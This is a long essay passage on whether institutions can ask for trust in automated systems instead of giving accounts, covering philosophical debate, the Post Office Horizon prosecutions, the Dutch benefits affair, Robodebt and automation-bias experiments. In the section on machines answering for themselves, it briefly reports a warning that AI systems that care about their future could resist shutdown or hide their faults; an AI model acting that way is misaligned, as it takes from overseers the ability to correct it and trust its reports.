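Bryson (2018) challenges the second premise most directly. In *No One Should Trust AI*, she argues that trust is a relationship between peers and that software is not a peer of the people who use it. She also thinks that nobody should need to trust an AI system, because its makers can build it so that people know how likely it is to do its task and can hold the humans behind it to account when it causes damage. On this view, an office that can account for more of what its system does needs to ask for less trust.

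Bryson argues that complex systems can still be held accountable. For centuries, societies have held banks and governments accountable through accounts and logs of who did what and why, although the brains of the people who run these institutions are far more inscrutable than any software. She wants software developers to keep similar records of who wrote which code, when and why, which data they used, and how they tested the product before release and monitored it afterwards. If something goes wrong, she thinks developers should be liable unless they can prove that they took this care.

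Bryson's comparison works well for the office's own conduct, which an auditor could check from good records without understanding the scores. It works less well for the claimant's question. If a caseworker had stopped her payments on a hunch, a tribunal would ask for his reasons, even though nobody can read his brain. The philosopher Amber Ross makes the general point that we may not demand a full account of how people reason, but we do expect them to give an explanation that makes sense to most others. The claimant could dispute the caseworker's explanation even if it poorly described what went on in his head.

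Bryson's own best example includes reasons of this kind. She wrote in 2018 that within a week of every death involving a driverless car, the world had known what the car's sensors detected, how its software interpreted the readings and why the car acted as it did. A log that records all this contains an explanation, but Bryson acknowledges that developers do not build all AI to this standard.

The disagreement depends on what "account" means, and people use the word loosely. Cranefield and Oren mention a review of 217 articles about accountability in non-governmental organizations, in which the reviewer counted 113 different conceptions. The argument about trust is valid only if the word keeps one meaning throughout. If powerful institutions owe an account only of their own conduct, good records and honest officials are enough, and nobody has to understand how each decision came about. If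 they also owe reasons for individual decisions, somebody has to understand those decisions. An account of conduct is enough for minor decisions. But a claimant who has lost her income and is given no reasons that she could dispute can only try to prove that she is honest in general, which is very hard. Institutions therefore seem to owe her reasons as well.

### Trusting the institution around the machine

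An office that adopts an opaque system can still investigate cases in other ways. Its staff could treat a high score only as a reason to open a file. An investigator would then read the claimant's bank statements, talk to her and reach a decision that the investigator could explain, even though nobody would understand the score. The Department for Work and Pensions handles requests for advance payments in a similar way.

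Many writers argue that trust belongs with the institution. In *Transparency and the Black Box Problem* (2021), von Eschenbach argues that AI always works within a larger system of people, organizations and technology, and that making this system more trustworthy is a more fruitful way to establish trust than trying to make the machine transparent. Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) uses the example of an eBay auction. A buyer relies on the website to work and on its software to suggest suitable products, but she trusts the company to protect her from fraud and to act against sellers who break the rules. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) similarly argues that people trust an arrangement of institutions, professionals and ways of holding them to account, rather than an AI system by itself.

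This objection is strong against the claim that opaque systems *must* destroy the ability to explain, but weaker against the claim that they remove the motive to keep that ability. The benefits office may have bought its software to spend less time on each file, so the investigators who can work through a case unaided are an expense it hoped to cut. At first they might check every flag. After a year of correct flags, a manager might ask them to check one in ten, and when two of them retire, the office might not replace them. None of these decisions is unreasonable, but together they leave the office with nobody who can explain why a claimant's payments stopped.

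Legal liability has the opposite effect, since an office that must pay for wrongful suspensions has a reason to keep people who can spot them. DeBardeleben considers the objection that liability is already enough, because regulators hold companies accountable, not autopilots or medical devices. He thinks this is partly right, but that "who pays after failure" is a separate question from what prevents a bad action. Liability protects people in advance only if the company responds by setting up working checks. Without them, a wrongly suspended claimant still has to pay rent while waiting for compensation.

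An institution also cannot assume that people will trust it. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* reports research suggesting that people who have experienced surveillance, discrimination or exclusion may have rational grounds to distrust AI systems, even ones that formally comply with ethical principles. Trusting an institution is better than trusting a machine because the institution has people who can answer questions. If it has let those people go, a claimant has little reason to trust it more than the machine.

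### The dispute over "trustworthy AI"

In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published guidelines for "trustworthy AI". The Open Knowledge Foundation lists the guidelines' seven requirements, which include human oversight, technical robustness, transparency and accountability. Supporters of the guidelines can therefore answer the charge that trust takes the place of an account. By this definition, an AI system for which nobody is accountable is not trustworthy, so an official who asks for trust instead of giving an account is misusing the word.

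The Open Knowledge Foundation accepts the definition but objects to the label. The requirements cover both a tool's performance and the oversight around it, which is much harder to build, but a phrase such as "trustworthy AI" draws attention to the tool. Accountability then becomes one bullet point among seven. People in aviation talk about safety and compliance rather than trustworthy planes, and they place their trust in pilot training, design oversight and the law. The foundation fears that officials could treat the label like the one on organic fruit and stop asking whether a tool suits a particular use, or whether they should use it at all. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two academic conferences on AI ethics, found that researchers pay too little attention to how a focus on compliance might encourage "ethics washing", in which organizations complete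 the required procedures without dealing with the reasons people distrust them.

Other critics think that the phrase "trustworthy AI" makes no sense. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (Freiman, 2022) takes its title from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the Commission's group. Metzinger argued that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy, and called the whole idea a marketing story that industry had invented. He and another member, Mark Coeckelbergh, later wrote that the few ethicists among the group's 52 members had been a fig leaf. The complaint about the concept is independent of the complaint about industry, which could have too much influence over the guidelines whether or not machines can be trustworthy.

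Ryan makes the most detailed conceptual case. He compares three theories of trust. All three require the person who trusts to have confidence in someone's ability and to be vulnerable if they fail, and machines can satisfy these conditions. The *rational* theory requires nothing more and treats trust as a prediction about what someone will do. Ryan thinks this describes only reliance. He borrows Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well because he fears legal penalties. They can predict that he will behave, but they hardly trust him. The *affective* theory adds that the trusted party must act from good will, and the *normative* theory adds that it must have a commitment to the person who trusts it and be a fitting target for blame if it fails. Software has no good will, and nobody can fittingly blame it. Ryan concludes that calling AI trustworthy diverts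 responsibility from the people who develop and use it, and he recommends the term "reliable AI".

The philosophers Charles Rathkopf and Bert Heinrichs argue that calls to trust AI face a dilemma. If trust is a relationship of the kind people have with one another, asking people to trust AI is incoherent, because AI cannot take part in such a relationship. If trust is an unquestioning attitude, as Nguyen proposes, people can trust AI, but encouraging them to do so would be careless, because those who deploy or regulate AI have no right to stop questioning it. Rathkopf and Heinrichs also reject defining "trustworthy" as "accurate enough to justify belief", because counting a system's errors does not reveal what kind of errors they are, and machines sometimes make bizarre mistakes that no person would.

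The charge of carelessness is weaker than it seems, because caseworkers can accept scores without question as long as someone else keeps testing the system. Their trust becomes careless when the people responsible for questioning the system stop doing so. Rathkopf and Heinrichs themselves want most people to be able to ignore the regulation of AI and get on with their lives.

The charge of incoherence matters even less to the claimant. Ryan may be right that "reliable" is the better word, but the caseworker told the claimant that the system was reliable and still did not explain why the payments had stopped. An office could remove "trust" from all its letters and keep making the same excuse. Freiman doubts that policymakers will give up the phrase "trustworthy AI" and suggests that critics focus instead on who holds power over these systems and on what public distrust reveals.

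It is unclear how often people accept trust in place of an explanation. British courts relied on figures from an accounting system called Horizon to convict people who ran local post offices, so the excuse can succeed even when the stakes are high. But it does not always succeed. Many computer scientists treated unfair discrimination as a fault that developers had a duty to correct, and designed training methods to reduce it, although Cooper and colleagues point out that they could have dismissed it as a bug or an unavoidable property of machine learning. The fourth premise is therefore true of some institutions and audiences, and critics have to show that it is true in the case they are criticizing.

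### Whether a machine could answer for itself

According to a slide in a 1979 IBM presentation, "a computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, quotes the slide and notes that computers now help make high-stakes decisions in more and more fields.

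Cranefield and Oren question the first half of the slide by asking what it would take for a software agent, a program that acts with some independence, to take part in accountability itself. Such an agent would work out what it had to account for, keep the necessary records, answer questions and demand accounts from other agents. It could point to circumstances beyond its control and receive better instructions as a result of the exchange. Cranefield and Oren also stress that accountability has purposes other than punishment, such as correcting the error, compensating the victim or preventing a repeat. A benefits system of this kind might tell the claimant which records raised her score, accept her correction and restart her payments the same afternoon. Many claimants would prefer that to a letter from a caseworker who doesn't know why the score rose.

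DeBardeleben argues that people who expect to answer for their decisions behave differently *before* they decide, because their jobs and reputations depend on it. Today's AI systems lack this incentive because they have no career or professional standing to lose. Engineers can retrain a system or switch it off, but he regards this as repair rather than a penalty. A system may be able to predict that an action will cause harm and still have nothing at stake. Developers might one day build systems that care about their own future, but he warns that such a system could resist being shut down or hide its faults. Bryson objects that if the law treated AI systems as persons, corrupt owners would use them as "the ultimate shell company" to escape their own obligations.

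The fifth premise is therefore too broad. Software may be able to give reasons and respond to questions, two of the three stages in Bovens's account, but any serious consequences have to fall on people. A system that explains itself fluently could even make a better scapegoat, because a claimant who gets a polite, detailed reply may not think to ask who chose the threshold.

Some philosophers defend a wider idea of trust that includes machines. Freiman cites Braun, Bleher and Hummel, who point out that people trust prostheses, guide dogs and institutions. If they are right, Ryan is wrong to say that nobody can trust AI. But the argument about excuses doesn't depend on his view, because it concerns who can answer for a decision, and people often trust things that cannot answer for anything. Nguyen's climber trusts her rope completely. If it snaps, she will want an explanation from the company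 that made it or the person who inspected it, and her trust in the rope does not excuse either of them from giving one.

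## The Post Office Horizon prosecutions and the presumption that computers work

Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, the people who run local post offices, of theft, fraud and false accounting. Law Gazette reports that the evidence came from a computer that was not operating properly. The case is a good test of the argument about excuses, because a High Court trial and a public inquiry later established much of what people knew at the time. It fits the argument imperfectly, because the false figures could all be explained, and engineers at Fujitsu, which supplied the computer system, had traced some of them to their causes.

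### How Horizon produced false shortfalls

Most subpostmasters are self-employed, but they handle the Post Office's cash. From 1999 the Post Office, which the government owns, moved their accounts onto Fujitsu's system, Horizon. It recorded every sale, pension payment and delivery of cash, and calculated how much money the branch should have. At the end of each accounting period the subpostmaster counted the money in the branch, and if the count was lower than Horizon's figure, the difference was a shortfall. The usual contract made subpostmasters liable for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error, but in practice the Post Office expected them to cover any shortfall they could not explain.

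A shortfall can mean that money has gone missing or that the computer's figure is too high. Mr Justice Fraser's High Court judgment of December 2019 describes a case in which the figure was too high. In 2015 a subpostmistress from Dalmellington in Scotland tried to record a delivery of £8,000. The screen froze, she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. The system showed that £32,000 had arrived, so she appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu then found more than a hundred similar duplicates from the previous five years, most of which had since been corrected. An older fault, which Fujitsu did not fix until 2006, could stop the counters in a branch from sharing their records, so that one counter's records left out transactions entered at another.

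Horizon gave subpostmasters no way to dispute a shortfall on the screen. To start the next accounting period, they had to pay the money, agree to owe it, or enter a cash figure that matched Horizon's. Some who could not pay entered the matching figure, which is false accounting. Subpostmasters could therefore commit an offence over a shortfall that never existed.

Jo Hamilton, who ran a branch in Hampshire, rang the helpline about a shortfall of about £2,000. She followed the instructions, and the shortfall doubled. By the time the Post Office charged her with theft, it had reached £36,000. The Post Office's own investigator had reported finding no evidence of theft. She pleaded guilty to false accounting, and the Post Office dropped the theft charge. Many others made similar plea deals, and no court examined the software in those cases.

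### How the law came to presume that computers work

When the Post Office was planning Horizon, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 still required prosecutors to prove that a computer was operating properly before a court could admit a document it had produced. In July 1995 the head of the Post Office's criminal law division wrote to the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, to complain that this rule was "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint". In the letter, which Law Gazette quotes, the division head asked for a presumption that the machine was in working order and warned that prosecutions of subpostmasters might otherwise fail on technical grounds.

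*The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, a briefing note on the computer security blog Bentham's Gaze, reports that the Commission concluded in 1997 that section 69 served "no useful purpose" and recommended repealing it without a replacement. Without section 69, courts would presume that "mechanical instruments" had been in order unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the Commission took this to include computers. Parliament repealed the section in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, with effect from 2000.

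The resulting presumption is *rebuttable*, so evidence can defeat it. In principle, a defendant need only produce some evidence of a fault, and the prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the system was reliable. The Commission asked how defendants could find such evidence "without any knowledge of the working of the machine". It expected judges to demand very little from them, and believed that courts would not convict people merely for failing to produce evidence they could not obtain.

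The comparison with mechanical instruments encouraged this optimism. A stopped clock is usually easy to recognize, but a software fault may appear only when several unusual events happen together, and the wrong figure it produces can look just like a correct one. Bentham's Gaze also objects to treating whether a computer works as a yes-or-no question. All large systems contain bugs, so a court needs to know whether a bug could have produced the particular figure in front of it.

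### Why defendants could not rebut it

An accused subpostmaster could show the court her own receipts and say that she had taken nothing. But to show that Horizon was wrong, she needed Fujitsu's Known Error Log, in which engineers described faults and how to deal with them, or the detailed transaction records that the Post Office could request from Fujitsu. Defence lawyers who asked for such documents had to explain why they were relevant, which was hard to do without already knowing about the faults recorded in them. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* says that a defendant can rebut the presumption only with evidence unlikely to be available without access to the system.

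English law tries to solve this problem by requiring prosecutors to disclose material that might help the defence. But the Post Office brought most of these prosecutions itself. It was the supposed victim, investigator and prosecutor, and it decided what to disclose about a system its business depended on.

Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went on trial in 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000. Her lawyers had asked repeatedly for records of Horizon's faults. Their expert could suggest what might have gone wrong, but he lacked the data to show that it had. Days before the trial, the Post Office's criminal lawyers received a note about a bug that had put the accounts of dozens of branches out of balance, but they did not give it to the defence. The jury convicted Misra, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. Afterwards a Post Office lawyer told colleagues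 he hoped the verdict would discourage others from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon".

Misra's trial also shows that the presumption was only part of the problem. Because she had challenged Horizon, the Post Office called Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, to give evidence about the system rather than relying on the presumption alone. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, a press release from January 2025, attributes the miscarriages of justice to "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence". It adds that no change to the presumption could stop people from misleading a court.

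The presumption that computers work made the Post Office's conduct much less risky, although the ministry is right that a different presumption would not have made the Post Office honest. Under the presumption, prosecutors could often avoid asking Fujitsu about Horizon's faults. If they had needed to prove in each contested case that Horizon's figures were reliable, they would have had to ask, and a false answer would have been a lie to the court.

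Keeping section 69 might not have saved the subpostmasters, because the courts had made it easy to satisfy. In 1993 the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were working, although she was no computer expert. The Post Office could probably have found a manager to give similar evidence about Horizon. In the 1990s, while section 69 was still law, some subpostmasters used an earlier program called Capture, which ran on individual computers. Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for its users, told the House of Lords that the program was faulty, and the government has agreed to compensate them. *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Post Office was opposing an appeal against a Capture conviction. If such convictions prove unsafe, section 69 will have failed to prevent them.

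### Who knew about the faults

Fujitsu's support engineers knew the most about Horizon's faults because they investigated them every day. Richard Roll, one of those engineers in the early 2000s, told the High Court in 2019 that they could change a branch's records from Fujitsu's offices. The Post Office had denied for years that anyone could do this without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The judge, Mr Justice Fraser, found that the engineers could. He also found that bugs had caused apparent shortfalls on numerous occasions, and that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust". He compared the Post Office's insistence that Horizon was reliable to maintaining that the earth is flat.

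The Post Office received two warnings about Horizon evidence in July 2013. A barrister, Simon Clarke, advised it that Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of, and that it should not use him as an expert witness again. Jenkins later told the public inquiry that nobody had properly explained an expert witness's duties to him. Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants that the Post Office had hired, also reported bugs affecting 76 branches. The Post Office stopped bringing prosecutions that relied on Horizon but did not tell the people it had already convicted about Clarke's advice. It ended Second Sight's work in 2015.

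Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the inquiry, published the first volume of his report in July 2025. He concluded that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original Horizon could make errors, yet the Post Office had "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". He could not rule out that the scandal had led 13 people to kill themselves.

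The Post Office also neglected evidence from the subpostmasters. One unexplained shortfall might suggest a dishonest subpostmaster, but hundreds of similar reports in the years after a new system arrived should have suggested a problem with the system. The Post Office could have compared these reports, but each subpostmaster knew only about her own branch, and many later said that helpline staff had told them nobody else was having trouble. Some subpostmasters eventually found one another and formed a campaign group in 2009.

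People inside the Post Office differed in how they trusted Horizon. Investigators who had never heard of the error log trusted it blindly, because nothing they would see could have revealed a fault. The lawyers who received the 2010 note and the managers who read Clarke's advice had been told of specific faults, so their conduct was obstinate at best. Judges and juries were in the worst position, because they could imprison people and depended on the Post Office to tell them about any faults.

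Under the argument about excuses, an institution with an opaque system loses either the ability to explain it or the motive. Fujitsu could still explain Horizon, but the Post Office had lost the motive to do so. Horizon was opaque to subpostmasters and courts mainly because of secrecy, so disclosure would have removed much of the opacity. That disclosure came only after a group action by 555 claimants forced it. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, finding that the failures of investigation and disclosure made the prosecutions an affront to the conscience of the court. Legislation at Westminster and in Scotland quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024.

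### The case for keeping a presumption

The presumption has outlived the scandal partly because criminal trials now rely so heavily on computer evidence. In February 2026, the House of Lords debated a proposal by campaigning peers to remove the presumption. The justice minister, Baroness Levitt, accepted that it can create "an enormous obstacle for defendants", but pointed out that the evidence in ordinary trials includes text messages, emails, medical records and printouts from the vehicle licensing agency. She warned that a general duty to prove every computer reliable could bring the criminal courts to a standstill (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

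Requiring proof that computers work would burden other people too. An assault victim might wait longer for a trial because the defendant demanded proof that her phone had recorded his threats correctly, even if he did not dispute sending them. Defendants also rely on computer evidence, such as location data showing they were elsewhere. A prosecutor who had to prove that a common messaging app was reliable would need help from a company that may be in another country and has no interest in the case.

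These are good reasons not to demand proof in every case, but weaker reasons to presume that a system works when the defendant disputes its output and the case depends on it. A text message usually has a sender and a recipient who can both say whether it is genuine, and each may have a copy. But the only people who could check Horizon's figure for a branch worked for the Post Office or Fujitsu.

The government's call for evidence, which ran from January to April 2025, proposed treating two kinds of computer evidence differently. According to Law Gazette, reform would cover evidence "generated by software", including AI, but not evidence that a device had "merely captured or recorded", such as photographs and breath-test readings. Sam De Silva, a technology lawyer, thought the line might be hard to draw, because even a device that seems very simple may contain some software.

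### Proposals for reform

PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project based at Northumbria University, suggested replacing that line with three levels of scrutiny. Regulated devices that follow fixed rules would receive the least, partly automated technologies more, and complex probabilistic systems the most. The proposal would also move the burden of proof to the prosecution. It would protect routine evidence while recognising that breath-testing devices contain software. Courts would still have to decide which level applies to a system like Horizon, which followed fixed rules but was large and hard to check.

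Bentham's Gaze proposes that if a party has reasonable grounds for challenging important computer evidence, the other side should first have to search for documents on the system's known bugs, its audits, and how its managers handled errors and changes. If these documents revealed serious problems or were inadequate, a more detailed examination would follow. Any well-run system should already have such records, so producing them should not cost much. In Misra's case, this procedure would have brought out the Known Error Log before the trial, provided someone at the Post Office or Fujitsu had searched honestly. The proposal therefore calls for evidence that a person with suitable authority and knowledge carried out the search.

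Campaigners in the House of Lords first tried to bring section 69 back. After Levitt objected that this was too broad, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed a narrower clause at the next stage of the Victims and Courts Bill, on 10 March 2026. It would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence in any of three situations:

- nobody challenged it;
- the court thought that nobody could reasonably challenge it;
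- the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

An undisputed text message would have passed the first test easily, so Levitt's main objection is much weaker against this version. Lord Arbuthnot, another long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, added that France, Germany and India all set stricter conditions for computer evidence and that their criminal courts still functioned. Parallel Parliament records that he took the comparison from a letter Levitt had sent him that day. The clause is weakest in its third test, because a judge who heard a confident engineer and never saw the error log might well have been reasonably satisfied about Horizon. Chakrabarti's clause left the details to rules of court, so its effect would have depended largely on whether those rules required the kind of disclosure that Bentham's Gaze recommends.

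### The law in December 2026

Chakrabarti withdrew her clause after Levitt offered to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts run criminal cases. Arbuthnot was willing to give Levitt the benefit of the doubt, but said this route left in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable". The Bill became law that spring.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, made up of judges and lawyers, writes the rules. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer was working. The committee approved some draft amendments for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The amendments were narrower than the campaigners had wanted. They were meant to make prosecutors comply with existing law on business records and on computer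 output that depends on information a person has entered.

The next set of rules, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), did not include them and left the part on hearsay evidence unchanged. Most of these rules took effect on 5 October. Rules of procedure may not be enough in any case. At its June meeting, the committee agreed that such rules could not decide whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption about computers is also part of the common law. As of December 2026, courts in England and Wales therefore still presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not.

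AI could make the presumption harder to defend. In the March debate, reproduced in Westminster Brief, Baroness Hamwee recalled wondering how it would feel to go to prison on evidence that "could not be explained". With full disclosure, an expert could have explained many of Horizon's errors to a jury, but a defendant might obtain every document about a machine-learning system and still not learn why it had identified her. She could at least find out how often it made mistakes and on what kinds of cases, which is more than Misra learned about Horizon.

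### The Dutch benefits affair and Robodebt

From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to decide which applications for childcare benefit its staff should examine. According to Amnesty International's 2021 report on the affair, the model gave each application a risk score and passed those with the highest scores to an official. The official was not told why a score was high. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Parents then received demands for more documents, often without learning what the authority suspected and therefore what they had to disprove.

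This case is closer than Horizon to the benefits office that stops a claimant's payments because she scored 87, since the staff could not see how the model produced its scores. But some of the harm had other causes. Officials also opened fraud investigations into whole groups of parents who had used the same childcare agency. When they found a small error, such as a missing signature or an unpaid contribution, they often demanded the whole year's benefit back, which could be tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court upheld this strict reading of the law until 2019. A parliamentary committee called the result an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned in January 2021. Better explanations of the scores would have helped some parents defend themselves, but would not have changed the repayment rule.

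Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, used a calculation simple enough to do by hand. It compared the earnings people had reported to the benefits agency with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person did not supply further evidence, the system divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings for every fortnight.

Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and properly claimed benefits for the other half. Her earnings of $26,000 average $1,000 a fortnight over the year. The calculation would therefore assign her $1,000 of income in each fortnight when she had earned nothing, and the agency would bill her for benefits she had been entitled to. To disprove the debt, she might have to find payslips from several years earlier. As in the Horizon cases, an institution assumed that its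 figure was right and left the other person to prove otherwise.

The government eventually agreed to repay or cancel debts worth about A$1.7 billion for more than 400,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It also found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not fit the law.

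The flaw in Robodebt was visible without an error log or a computer scientist. An official could have explained the method in a sentence, and anyone who had worked irregular hours could have spotted the mistake. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaged income could not prove a debt. The agency did not appeal, so no higher court considered his reasoning, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The agency kept issuing debts calculated the same way for another two years.

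## Experiments on why people stop checking machines

The Post Office had a motive for not looking into Horizon's faults, but people without such a motive also stop checking machines, even pilots whose lives depend on their instruments. Psychologists have run experiments on this habit since the early 1990s, first in simulated cockpits and more recently with chatbots.

### Errors of commission and omission

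Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A caseworker makes an error of *commission* if she stops an honest claimant's payments because of a high fraud score, even though the bank statements on file contradict it. She makes an error of *omission* if she misses a forged payslip because a low score didn't alert her to it.

People also overlook things when they work without a machine, so omissions alone do not show that automation is to blame. Skitka compared people working with and without an automated aid in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges. They had to press a button whenever they passed a marker on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had an aid that told them when to respond. Skitka warned them that the aid made mistakes but that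 the gauges and the map were always correct. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions about another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none, although the correct information was on the same screen.

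These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed its instructions. Lee and See distinguish between trust, which is an attitude, and reliance, which is a behaviour, and the students' reliance did not depend on a high level of trust. An office that surveys its staff and finds them sceptical of its software therefore cannot assume that they check it.

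The aided students nevertheless did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the unaided students. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events where the aid worked and about six fewer right on the 12 where it failed. The aid was therefore worth having unless a mistake on one of those 12 events did nearly twice as much harm as a mistake on one of the others. In a real cockpit such a mistake might do far more harm, for example if the aid failed to announce a fire.

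### How complacency develops

According to Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review of how people use automation, how well people monitor a machine depends partly on their workload and on how reliable and consistent the machine is. Poor monitoring of a machine that seems to be working is usually called *complacency*.

In 1993 Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh showed that busy people miss more of an automated system's failures when its reliability is constant. Their participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automated system handled the engine. The system's reliability stayed the same for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. The first group caught about a third of the system's failures and the second about four in five. When watching the engine was their only job, participants caught nearly all the failures.

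Parasuraman later reviewed the research with Dietrich Manzey in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that people become complacent when manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone does not remove it.

People have less reason to check software as it improves, because each check is less likely to find an error. They also get less practice at recognizing one. Suppose a caseworker takes five minutes to check a score. If one score in ten is wrong, she finds a mistake every 50 minutes on average. If one in a thousand is wrong, she must check for more than 80 hours to find one, while other claimants wait.

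The psychologist Neville Moray objected that missing a failure does not prove complacency. Someone with several instruments to watch should look only occasionally at one that rarely fails, and will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it does. To prove that she was complacent, researchers would have to show that she looked less often than she should have. By this standard, a person who misses a failure isn't necessarily to blame, but an institution still has a problem if every caseworker sensibly decides that her time is better spent on something else, because then nobody checks the scores.

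The cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which Lee and See use as an example of overtrust, ran aground in June 1995 on its way from Bermuda to Boston with about 1,500 people aboard. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the cable to its satellite-navigation antenna had come loose soon after departure. The receiver then estimated the ship's position from its speed and heading, ignoring wind and current, and the autopilot steered by these estimates. The receiver indicated the change only by a brief alarm and a few small letters on its display.

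The officers on watch continued to plot the ship's position every hour, but they took it from the same receiver and did not compare it with the ship's separate radio-navigation system, which would have revealed the error. One officer mistook a different buoy for the one he expected to pass. Another did not see the next buoy but reported that the ship had passed it. More than a day after leaving Bermuda, the *Royal Majesty* hit a shoal near Nantucket, about 17 miles off course. Nobody was hurt. The officers' hourly checks could not have revealed the receiver's fault, so their trust in it meets the definition of blind trust.

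### An assistant that was secretly wrong

Unlike a receiver, which gives only a position, a chatbot gives an answer with reasons in fluent prose. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested what people do with such answers in three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, each an attempt at one puzzle. They preregistered the experiments, recording their predictions and planned analyses in advance.

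Each participant tried seven puzzles designed to have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult a version of ChatGPT as much or as little as they liked before answering. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short explanation.

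In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Another 238 could consult the assistant, and did so on just over half of the puzzles. They got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. When they consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, so they noticed some of its errors but not many.

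Having the assistant also raised people's average confidence rating to 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people working alone. Confidence did not fall significantly among people whose assistant was wrong more often. Shaw and Nave call this pattern *cognitive surrender*, in which people adopt an AI system's answer as their own with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a tool, such as a calculator, as part of one's own reasoning.

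In the second experiment, with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. On a puzzle without the assistant, time pressure reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who consulted the assistant at least twice, accuracy fell from 80.0% to 71.3% when it was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. Hurried users with a correct assistant were still far more accurate than people who worked alone with unlimited time. Participants followed wrong advice about as often with the time limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). The pressure mainly affected those who rejected the wrong advice, who then usually failed to find the right answer themselves.

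The third experiment, with 450 people, tested a way to make participants more careful. Some of them earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they received, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad.

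| Puzzles answered correctly | No assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Even the careful participants lost nearly 19 percentage points when the assistant was wrong, and they still followed most of its wrong answers. The same people received both the money and the feedback, so the experiment cannot show which helped more. An office could offer bonuses for accuracy more easily than immediate feedback, since it may take months to find out whether a suspended claimant was honest. Participants rated their confidence after every puzzle, before getting any feedback, and were about as confident after wrong advice as after right advice.

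Across the three experiments, wrong advice did the most damage to people who said they trusted AI, and less to those who did well on a short intelligence test or enjoyed effortful thinking.

### How far the puzzle results apply

Few people would keep using an assistant that was wrong half the time, but participants in the first two experiments had no warning that this one was, and no feedback to show them. If their own experience of chatbots had been good, it was reasonable to follow this one. Participants who received feedback had less excuse, but even they had only seven puzzles in which to learn how unreliable the assistant was.

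Even this unreliable assistant did not reduce people's accuracy overall. In the first experiment, the average of 71.0% and 31.5% is about 51%, higher than the 45.8% people scored alone. If people had used the assistant the same way regardless of its accuracy, it would have raised their average score as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. The experiments therefore show that people adopt a machine's errors along with its correct answers, but not that they would be better off without it.

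The 79.8% figure also overstates the assistant's influence, because its wrong answers were ones people tend to think of anyway. In the first experiment, participants consulted the assistant and followed it on about 42% of the puzzles where it was set to be wrong, yet their accuracy on those puzzles was only 14 percentage points lower than that of people working alone. So in about two-thirds of the cases where participants followed a wrong answer, they would probably have got the puzzle wrong without help.

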